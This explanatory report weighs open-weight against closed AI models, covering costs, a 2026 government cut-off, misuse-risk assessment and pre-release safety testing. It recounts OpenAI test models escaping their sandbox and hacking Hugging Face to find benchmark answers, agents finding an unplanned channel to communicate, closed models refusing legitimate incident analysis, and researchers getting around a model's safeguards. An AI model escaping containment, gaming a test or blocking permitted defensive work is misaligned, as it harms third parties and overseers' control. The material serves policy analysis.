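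Reports differ on which of Revolut's AI costs fell by 90%. TechRadar's *'We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI'* describes a lower cost per token, while CzechCrunch's *Revolut vyměnil Claude za čínské modely* quotes Abitbol as saying that the whole bill is a tenth of what it was. Revolut also removed its engineers' token limits, so if they now use more tokens, the bill fell by less than the cost per token.

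By a rough calculation, a 90% saving is plausible for the chips alone. Revolut had allowed each engineer $300 a month for Claude Code, according to Xataka's *Revolut pasa de Claude Code o Codex*. If all 2,000 engineers had spent the full allowance, the bill would have been $7.2 million a year. CzechCrunch cites an estimate that 56 chips would cost $1.7 million to $2.2 million to buy. Spread over three years, the higher figure is about $730,000 a year, or about a tenth of the old budget.

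But Key4biz's *Revolut molla Claude e preferisce modello open weight cinese* warns that the 90% saving figure may leave out cloud infrastructure, specialist staff and monitoring. If those cost another $2 million a year, an assumed figure, the saving would be 62%, which is still substantial for a company of Revolut's size.

Some of the saving may also come from using a cheaper model, which could be a smaller closed one. Another Revolut employee said that matching the model to the task can cut costs up to eightfold without losing quality, according to Air Street Press' *How Revolut runs AI at scale*. Revolut still uses closed models for its hardest problems and for work with images, which GLM can't handle.

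Abitbol also reports that engineers spend 60% less time coding and finish tasks 70% sooner. Key4biz notes that Revolut did not separate the effect of the new model from that of lifting the token limits. Abitbol presented some of these results at a conference run by Nvidia, which has an interest in persuading companies to run their own models.

Smaller companies may find the saving hard to repeat. Revolut's team spent months tuning its system to cut the wait for an answer to begin from more than ten seconds to under two. Companies must also keep their chips busy, because an idle chip costs almost as much as one in use. imec's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* found that utilisation greatly affected the costs of the setups it tested.

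imec, a Belgian research centre, also compared quality on 64 real coding tasks. A model small enough for a single chip solved about a third of them, while a closed frontier model solved 40. The largest open-weight model matched the frontier model but needed a server with eight B200 chips.

Large companies are interested in open-weight models despite these difficulties. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the German software company SAP has replaced some of its most expensive models with open-weight ones. In a Capgemini survey, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year.

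### Why several hosts lower the price

A company that can't keep its own chips busy can pay a host to run an open-weight model. Suppose ten hosts offer the same model, and each spends about $1 on chips and electricity to generate a million tokens. If one charges $1.50 and another $1.30, customers have little reason to choose the first, because they can switch hosts without changing models. The hosts can keep undercutting one another until the price is only slightly above $1. After that, a host can charge less only by running the model more efficiently.

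A closed developer's competitors sell different models. A customer who leaves Claude for Gemini will get different answers and may have to rewrite prompts and test the new model. The difficulty of switching allows Anthropic to charge more than its computing costs.

Featherless, an independent host, sells a private GLM-5.2 service for a flat $7,500 a month. *Featherless launches fixed-fee GLM 5.2 private cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports the company's claim that a team using 100 billion tokens a month would pay 94% less than with GPT-5.5. That claim assumes very heavy use. GPT-5.5 costs about $1.30 per million tokens by Featherless's figures, so a team using fewer than 5.8 billion tokens a month would pay less for the closed model.

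GLM-5.2's plain MIT licence lets hosts compete in this way, but Moonshot's licence condition for large hosts could keep Kimi K3's price above the cost of computing. The letter's argument about competition is therefore weaker for K3, the best open-weight model, than for models with permissive licences.

Hosts may also offer slightly different versions of a model under the same name. Revolut saved about 40% of its chip capacity by storing GLM's weights less precisely, and it limited how much text the model could handle at once. A host can make the same changes to lower its price, so customers need to compare answer quality as well as price.

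### The June 2026 cut-off

Customers' control over the model matters most when a hosted service stops. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including American customers. Some accounts, including the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), mention only users outside the United States.

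On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a group of American users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if it was right, the order took a service away from its customers without removing the ability that worried the government.

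Few customers can have come to depend on Fable 5, because it had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. The episode is better evidence of how quickly a government can cut off a hosted model than of how much damage a cutoff would do. An order that covered every American model, or lasted a year, would be much more serious.

A future order could also cut off foreign customers without disrupting American ones if providers checked users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls for such checks.

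A company running a downloaded model on its own computers would have lost nothing in June, but one that rents computers still depends on their owner. CzechCrunch reports that Revolut runs GLM on dedicated chips in the United States. An American order to the data centre could interrupt that service, although Revolut could move its copy of the weights elsewhere.

Europe has limited capacity for such a move. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) cites official figures showing that the EU relies on foreign countries for 70% of its cloud computing. The United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. European politicians responded to the cut-off by calling for more home-grown AI, but Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that businesses warned isolation would be inefficient.

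### Concentration of power

The June order also supports a broader argument for open weights. If a few companies own the best models, they can decide who uses them, for what purposes and at what price, and their government can make some of those decisions for them. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of that control.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, made a personal version of this argument on 22 November 2026. In a post reproduced by NDTV, he accused Amodei of exaggerating AI's dangers so that governments would outlaw open models and "*he* would stay in control". LeCun offered no evidence of this motive, and Amodei has publicly opposed a ban. But the general argument doesn't depend on Amodei's motives, because even a well-meaning company would have this power.

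Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, raised a similar concern about countries, telling Fortune that he did not want "two hegemons who each control part of the world".

One reply is that free weights are of little use to people who can't afford the hardware. A B200 chip has about 180 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights alone fill nearly nine chips. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so K3 needs two. At the chip prices implied by CzechCrunch's estimate for Revolut, the 16 chips would cost $490,000 to $630,000, not counting the rest of the equipment.

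The chips must also hold each user's conversation, which takes 6 to 26 gigabytes per user for GLM-5.1, according to *La fintech Revolut divise par dix ses coûts de codage*. If K3 needs about the same, two servers would have enough memory left for roughly 50 to 220 people at once.

A bank or a ministry can afford to host a large open-weight model itself. Most individuals and small charities can't, but they can still choose among hosting providers. Open weights therefore spread control over a model to many organisations, though not to everyone. They do much less to spread the ability to build the next model, which takes far more computing power than running an existing one.

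The other reply is that users may become dependent on Chinese developers instead. Nearly all the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and in November a company that accepted only American open-weight models would have had to use a Google model that K3 would beat in 55% of votes. If Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing weights, users would keep the models they had, though these would fall further behind each month. Users would still have time to find an alternative, which Anthropic's customers did not have in June.

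Users who depend on a model also depend on whatever its developer trained into it. Chinese developers work under their government's rules on political content, and researchers have found signs of censorship in some downloadable Chinese models. Users can fine-tune a model to correct a bias they know about, but Digitalic points out that they can't verify how someone else trained it. Such bias matters more to a school or a news service than to a bank that mainly wants help with code.

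Abitbol says Revolut sends no data to China, because it uses only the weights. Using Z.ai's GLM still carries a political risk. The United States put Z.ai on a list of companies with restricted access to American technology in January 2025, citing alleged military ties, and American officials considered banning Chinese open models in July 2026. A European company that switched to GLM to protect itself from American decisions could still be affected by them, especially if it rents chips in the United States.

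Europe could rely on Mistral instead, but Nolan notes that its models lag behind the American ones. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should develop smaller, more efficient models rather than try to match the largest American systems. Smaller models would need less hardware, but judging by imec's coding test, they could do much worse on difficult work.

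## How does releasing weights change the risk of misuse?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see how people use the model, stop a particular user or take the model back. The added risk depends on what attackers could already do and how quickly defenders can respond. The case for withholding weights is strongest in biology, where building a defence can take years. In cybersecurity, open weights help both attackers and defenders, and the evidence doesn't yet show who gains more.

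### The controls a developer gives up

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks*. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could find these cases partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that misused its models and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had run a downloaded model on their own computers, its developer would not have seen what they were doing.

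Some monitoring is still possible after a release. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note that companies hosting open-weight models know which models they are running, so a developer could work with them to watch for misuse. But someone planning serious harm can avoid those hosts.

The provider of a closed model can close a user's account if it finds misuse, but the developer of an open-weight model can only forbid harmful uses in the licence. Breaches are hard to detect, and a licence is unlikely to deter someone who intends to commit a crime.

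The third control is the power to withdraw or correct the model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted an unreleased prototype that had taken part in its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. A developer can't do that to copies on other people's computers. Even a limited release can become permanent. Meta gave the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but the weights leaked within about a week, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023).

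A corrected version of an open-weight model helps only if people switch to it. Seger and colleagues explain that people have a reason to install ordinary software updates because these often protect them from attack. But a safety update to a model often removes an ability, so anyone who wants that ability has a reason to keep the old version. Anyone with the weights can also remove the model's safeguards through further training.

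Hardware costs offer limited protection against misuse. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent $1.7 million to $3.4 million training the largest Llama 2 model, whereas renting the chips to run it cost about $4 an hour. Kimi K3 needs far more chips, but someone who wanted only a few answers could rent them briefly.

### How to work out the marginal risk

Someone who could misuse a model might be able to do the same harm without it, so Kapoor and colleagues assess the marginal risk of releasing it, which is the risk that the release adds to what people could already do. Their assessment has six steps, and the table shows their answers for one cyber threat, the automated search for software flaws.

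| Step | Question | Answer in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Lone hackers, small groups or states search for flaws automatically |
| 2. Existing risk | How serious is the threat without open-weight models? | Already serious, because attackers have long had automated tools |
| 3. Existing defences | What protects people now? | Layers of security, rewards for reporting flaws, and defenders' own searches |
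| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What do open-weight models add? | No known case of attackers using them successfully for this |
| 5. Ease of defence | Could defenders adapt? | Yes, partly by using models to find flaws and detect attacks |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What does the conclusion depend on? | Defenders keep better tools than attackers and invest in using them |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low, but did not expect this to hold for every cyber threat. They said that writing malicious software, for example, needed a separate analysis.

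Kapoor and colleagues discuss biology only briefly, but the same steps apply. The threat is that a person or small group without expert training uses a model to help develop a biological weapon. On existing risk, they point out that information about dangerous pathogens is already online. On defences, they suggest that information may not be the main barrier to developing a weapon, and that stronger protections may come later, between knowing how to make one and being able to do so.

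For the fourth step, they cite two studies from early 2024 which found that language models did not significantly improve access to the necessary information compared with the internet alone, suggesting a low marginal risk. The fifth step is less reassuring, since defenders can't fix a vulnerable population the way they can fix a program. The low-risk conclusion also assumes that models offer little beyond what people can look up, which is less likely to be true of a model that can help with practical laboratory problems.

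The team included people from Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that publish or promote open models, but their method doesn't always favour release. They found a considerable marginal risk from open image generators, which had made it much easier for people without technical skills to create sexual images of people without their consent.

The result also depends on what the open-weight model is compared with. It may add little to what people can find on the web but a lot to what they can get from a closed model with good monitoring. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the closed model's safeguards work, because users can get around those too.

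Comparing each release only with the previous one can hide a growing risk. Suppose ten successive open-weight models each multiply an attacker's chance of success by 1.1. Each increase looks small, but together they multiply the original chance by 1.1^10, or about 2.6. Assessments should also compare each new model with a fixed baseline.

Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework isn't enough by itself to determine whether to release a model. It doesn't compare the risk with the benefits, account for the downsides of withholding the model, or cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

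### Why some models may be too risky to publish

Seger and colleagues considered future models that match or outperform people on a broad range of intellectual tasks. They were concerned about extreme harm, such as an attack that kills tens of thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Models in 2023 probably could not cause such harm. But the researchers argued that some models likely to arrive soon could be so dangerous that the risks of publishing them would outweigh the benefits, "at least initially".

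Seger and colleagues accepted that open publication has usually helped defenders of ordinary software. Attackers can often find flaws without it, and it brings in more people to fix them. The fixes are usually easy to make, and automatic updates distribute them. Language models differ on all these points. Publishing weights gives attackers knowledge they would have struggled to get otherwise, researchers often can't tell why a model fails, and the developer can't make everyone install a correction. Seger and colleagues therefore tentatively concluded that publishing highly capable models would help attackers more than defenders.

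They recommended thorough risk assessments that consider how people might modify a model after release. Developers could meanwhile release models in stages or give researchers and auditors special access. A model might become safe to publish once society had better defences.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. They stressed that an incomplete analysis was not necessarily wrong, but said it was not enough to establish a higher marginal risk.

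The two papers differ mainly on what to do before good evidence exists. Developers can't take back weights once they publish them, which favours waiting if the possible harm is extreme. But until the weights are published, researchers can't study the model and customers can't run it themselves. If developers had to prove that a model could never contribute to serious harm, they could publish hardly anything useful.

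### How the evidence has moved since 2024

Models have become much more capable in both areas that worried Seger and colleagues. In 2023, the best models AISI tested could do cyber tasks suited to someone with less than a year of experience. In 2025, the best models began to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years. AISI reported in December 2025 that models were outperforming PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing experimental procedures and solving laboratory problems. Models first matched the experts on the open-ended questions in 2024 and exceeded them by up to 60% by the time of the report.

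These results weaken the claim that a model offers only what people can look up. They also fit an Anthropic forecast, which Seger and colleagues quoted in 2023, that models could begin to make biological misuse substantially easier within two to three years. But they don't show that a beginner with a model could carry out an attack, because advice that impresses an expert may not be enough for someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

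Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by months. If their lag in biology is similar to their lag in cyber capability, the open-weight models of late 2026 can do much of what the closed models AISI tested in 2025 could do. This is an inference, and it may not hold for a model whose developer removed dangerous biology from its training data.

Evidence of real attacks with these models is more limited. The security company Palo Alto Networks found a criminal using a DeepSeek model to run an automated hacking campaign, according to Punto Informatico's *Agente AI con DeepSeek usato per colpire server vulnerabili*. The agent chose its own targets and found 84 servers running the kind of software it was targeting. Both of its attempts to break in failed. The case shows that criminals are trying to use models from open-weight developers, but it adds little evidence about the effect of releasing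 weights, because the criminal may have used DeepSeek's API instead of downloading them.

Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate for software flaws is therefore out of date, but nobody has produced a reliable replacement. Attackers can now download a model that plans and carries out many steps of an attack, which the older search tools could not do. Defenders can use the same models. The sixth step in the table, whether defenders keep better tools and use them, has become the most important.

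### Does broad access help defenders more than attackers?

The July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, in the text that Microsoft hosts, concedes that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks.

Amodei disputed this in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July, three days after the letter. He thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more than defenders. His main example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well. He compared that defensive effort to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated vaccines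 against Covid-19.

Amodei opposes a ban partly because stopping American businesses from using open-weight models would not reduce misuse, since people planning attacks are unlikely to run legitimate businesses. A ban also would not address his greater fear, that an authoritarian government will gain military superiority through AI. The most dangerous model for that purpose might be one a government trains in secret and never publishes.

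He proposed limiting misuse by requiring tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He said the tests would have to be global to work, and thought China might agree because it would also suffer from a biological attack.

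Critics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the risks of open weights to protect its business from cheaper rivals, as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports. Mandatory tests would apply to Anthropic too, but they could give it an advantage. A test that accounted for changes people might make after release would be harder for an open-weight model to pass, while Anthropic could point to its monitoring and account controls. That advantage wouldn't make the test unreasonable, because Anthropic does have more control over its models after release than open-weight developers have over theirs.

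The letter and Amodei's reply are easier to reconcile if releasing weights affects cybersecurity and biology differently. A company that uses a model to find a flaw in its software can fix the flaw and send out an update, sometimes within days. Kapoor and colleagues add that defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do, so they can search for signs of attack on a large scale. In biology, defenders with the same model as attackers would still be at a disadvantage, because a vaccine designed with the model has to be tested, manufactured and delivered to millions of people.

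Even in cybersecurity, defenders may not benefit more than attackers, because an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them. Large software companies can search their code with the best models, but a small hospital may run old software that nobody updates. The letter's claim is most convincing for organisations that can act on what a model finds.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

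Supporters often cite the attack on Hugging Face as proof that defenders need open weights. On 16 July 2026 the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems and accessed some internal data and credentials. Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were several of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym. To measure their full ability, it had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and switched off the filters it uses in public products. The models escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

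The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline in Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). The models took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. They found some test answers, but Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that these belonged to a different test, CyberGym.

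Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its security staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events using frontier models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and so looked like part of an attack. The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours, when such work would usually take days.

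Hugging Face claimed only that AI had made the analysis much faster. Help Net Security goes further than this account supports when it writes that effective defence would have been impossible without leaving the closed models. The closed models also did not refuse everything. According to Forlini, Hugging Face's later report named them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said that they had refused a large part of the work.

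David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, saw the incident as a reason to loosen the limits on American models. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that the safeguards "actually impaired defensive security". They did impair it in this case, but removing them for everyone would also help attackers. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

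Closed providers can instead loosen their safeguards for defenders they have vetted. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. Doing so earlier would have solved much of the problem, but a company under attack may not have time to apply. Defenders would also still have to send their evidence to the provider. Hugging Face's logs referred to stolen credentials, and it avoided sending these to anyone else by running GLM-5.2 itself.

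Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Forlini that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in this conclusion. But OpenAI acknowledged in its own disclosure that Hugging Face was already using open models to investigate when the two companies made contact, which supports his account.

The case shows that safeguards on closed models can block legitimate defence, and that an open-weight model behind the frontier can still help against stronger attackers. Kapoor and colleagues anticipated part of the problem in 2024, writing that legitimate and malicious searches for software flaws are hard to tell apart.

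One incident can't show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall. Nobody used downloaded weights to attack Hugging Face, so the case is evidence that they help defenders, but not of how much they help attackers. Hugging Face also had its own security team and enough chips to run a large model. A fair comparison would need many incidents, including some where attackers used open-weight models against organisations with fewer resources.

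Nvidia nevertheless used the incident when it launched its Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July. The group promotes open models for defenders, who would need the chips that Nvidia sells.

### The lag as time to prepare

Closed models usually acquire a dangerous ability before open-weight ones do. During the lag, closed developers can warn governments and let defenders use the new model to find and fix flaws. When an open-weight model reaches the same level, attackers can use it without supervision, but defenders will already have fixed some of the flaws that were easiest to exploit. AISI estimated in July that the lag for cyber abilities was roughly 4 to 7 months, so defenders have about that long to prepare.

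To see why the length of the closed lead matters, suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software and companies fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month.

| Lag | Flaws left when an open-weight model catches up |
|---|---|
| 10 months | 107 |
| 7 months | 210 |
| 4 months | 410 |

Shortening the lag from ten months to four would leave attackers almost four times as many flaws to exploit. AISI's estimates of the lag have shortened since 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI considers this a problem because defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

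The lag may be somewhat longer in practice than in AISI's tests. The simulated networks have no staff trying to stop the attack, so an open-weight model that does well there may do worse against a company whose staff respond.

Relying on the lag is risky because it is not guaranteed. In the summer of 2024, an open-weight model matched the best closed one on Epoch AI's general index. If that happened with a dangerous ability, defenders would have no time to prepare. The lag also helps only those who can use the closed model in the meantime. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners, and Anthropic's safeguards on other models blocked much of Hugging Face's work.

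If Amodei is right that defences against biological misuse take years to build, a lag of a few months between closed and open models would be far too short to build them. Governments would have to start preparing before any model, closed or open, had the dangerous ability. Amodei's proposals to restrict chip exports and distillation might lengthen the lag, but probably not by enough to remove the need for this early start.

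A lag also delays the risk without removing it. An attacker can keep an open-weight model for years and use it against any system that still has an old flaw. AISI calls this a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

### Risks that closed models keep

A developer keeps control of a closed model only as long as nobody steals the weights. Seger and colleagues expected leaks to be frequent because the files are small enough to copy and share easily. A thief would gain the same freedom as someone who downloads a published model, but defenders would gain nothing and might not even know the model was in circulation. A secret theft could therefore be worse than an open release of an equally capable model.

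People also misuse closed models through ordinary accounts. Anthropic's September report covered eight months and described hackers whose methods resembled those of a group the US government has linked to Russian intelligence. LBC reports that these hackers used AI at nearly every stage of operations against Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic targets. Other users had Claude develop software for weapons, including missiles and armed drones. Anthropic found these users through monitoring, but its report includes only the misuse it noticed.

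Banning an account may not stop the person behind it. The traffic that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts that it called fraudulent. Those accounts were allegedly collecting training data rather than planning an attack, but they show how much a well-funded user can get from a closed model despite its account controls. A small group would find it harder to keep replacing accounts, so the controls probably work best against attackers with few resources.

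Outsiders may also fail to notice when a closed developer loses control of its own models. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the newly announced attack had affected OpenAI. OpenAI realised only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own models were responsible. Its August technical report also described earlier incidents, including one in May in which agents found an unexpected way to communicate with one another.

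The public learned of the July attack because it reached another company, which announced it. Publishing GPT-5.6 Sol's weights would not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI was still testing the models internally and never meant to release the prototype. Embedded evaluators might have noticed the earlier incidents in time.

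## Can a model's risk be tested and reduced before its weights are released?

A developer can estimate a model's risk before release by making a copy as dangerous as possible and measuring what it can do. The developer can also keep the model from learning some dangerous facts during training. Most of the evidence that this works comes from biological knowledge, and it would probably work less well against hacking skill. Testing protects people only if the developer would change its plans after a bad result.

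### Refusals can hide what a model knows

Developers of open-weight models have usually reported how often the finished model refuses unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that this isn't enough, because anyone with the weights can train the model further, and an attacker may therefore use a different version from the one the developer tested.

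Results for OpenAI's gpt-oss show how much further training can change a model's score. One test asks for written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score roughly 20%. The released model scores about zero because it always refuses, so someone who saw only that score could wrongly conclude that it knew nothing useful. A copy that OpenAI had trained further scored higher than the experts.

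A worst-case test measures altered copies like that one. The testers estimate how much skill, data and money an attacker might have, then use similar resources to alter their own copy. The result depends on that estimate, and a real attacker may later find a better method.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one copy of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They did not test the model's ability to improve itself, which OpenAI also tracks, because gpt-oss was not close to a dangerous level.

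The researchers compared their copies with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and in biology also with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, which a model reaches in biology if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

| Risk | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
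|---|---|---|
| Biology | One point better on one test, worse on OpenAI's others | Generally the most capable |
| Hacking | No better on any test | Not compared |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran its own biology tests. On average the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a web browser.

Extra training hardly improved gpt-oss at hacking. No model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or stopping too soon, and had little to do with security. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but so many would probably attract attention on a live system.

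OpenAI judged the release acceptable because the altered model was weaker overall than o3, which was below the High level, and because it added little to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss.

Both reasons are sound, but the measurements behind them are rough. The team did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so it probably underestimated what people could already do with them and overestimated the risk that gpt-oss added. But the team's training data were limited and its tools were simple, so a determined attacker might get more from gpt-oss than OpenAI did. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, because it was the main tester of a model it wanted to release.

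### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an open-weight model could be protected by keeping dangerous facts out of its training, since a model can't reveal facts it never learned. The researchers came from the UK's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models and would benefit if such releases could be made safer.

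The researchers first listed terms common in papers on dangerous biology. Their filter kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 91% of the main training text. The stricter version deleted the rest. A milder version, used in the last stage of training, ran documents with two or more terms through a small language model and kept those classified as harmless. This reduced the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

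The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, with and without filtering, and tested them on biology related to weapons. They had to choose the questions carefully, because a model can score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance, but filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

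The filtered models also resisted attempts to put the knowledge back through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Some fail even when a user fine-tunes the model for a harmless purpose, which did not happen with filtering.

But the 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think good data may be harder to get than computing power. The fairly harmless biology collection they used and the related test material cost more than $200,000 to create, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

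Filtering the training data does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well. A model with a search tool could look up what it lacks, although a person could also search without the model. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, did help when the prompt contained the answer. None of the defences held when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the information.

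O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering can remove general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. A model can learn these from almost any part of its training data, whereas it needs particular documents to learn a laboratory procedure.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous material from the training text and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way, and found no clear difference in biology. This suggests that light filtering achieves little, but it doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, since a model can learn a fact from the half of the documents that remain.

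### Training a part that can be removed

Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities, so a developer that wants to sell a full version to vetted laboratories and publish a safer one would have to train twice. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a method that needs only one training run. Most of them work at AE Studio, which collaborated with Anthropic.

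Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method that adds a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. Text about viruses always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only part of the time. Knowledge of viruses therefore collects in the module, which the developer can later delete. With four such subjects, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model, depending on which modules are deleted.

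For an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete the module before publishing. If it only switched the module off, anyone with the weights could switch it on again.

Roland and colleagues tested models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering at every size, and both methods became more effective as the models grew. This supports *Deep Ignorance*, though the researchers trained each of the two largest sizes only once.

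In practice, a developer will fail to identify some of the dangerous text, so the researchers ran a further experiment in which half of the training text was unlabelled. They measured how much ordinary training would produce the same skill as each model at predicting text on the removed subjects. The result was 60% of a full training run for the model with modules and 85% for the filtered model, which had therefore kept most of what it was supposed to lose. The researchers suspect that once a module has begun to specialise in a subject, it also absorbs what the model learns from unlabelled text about that subject.

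These are early results. The attempts to restore deleted knowledge used only about half a million tokens, 1/600 as many as in *Deep Ignorance*. The largest model tested was about 1/150 the size of GLM-5.3. Nobody has shown what happens when a developer fine-tunes such a model into a chatbot or an agent, and some dangerous knowledge may be too closely tied to useful knowledge to separate. Anthropic has not used the method in its production Claude models and is not sure it ever will. But in July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the work as one of the "promising methods" for making open-weight models safer.

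### GLM-5.3 and the limits of filtering

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 with its own measurements of the model's hacking ability. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that nobody had independently verified the measurements.

| Z.ai's test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 (closed, restricted) |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming software flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
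| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

The CyberGym score attracted attention, but it measures finding flaws, which is only the first part of an attack. GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5 at the second part, exploiting them. With four more hours, GLM-5.3 completed only 25 more tasks, while Mythos 5 completed 66 more. Results under time limits are also hard to compare, since noze found that on one such test, ExploitGym, Z.ai had adjusted the limit for each model's speed instead of using clock time.

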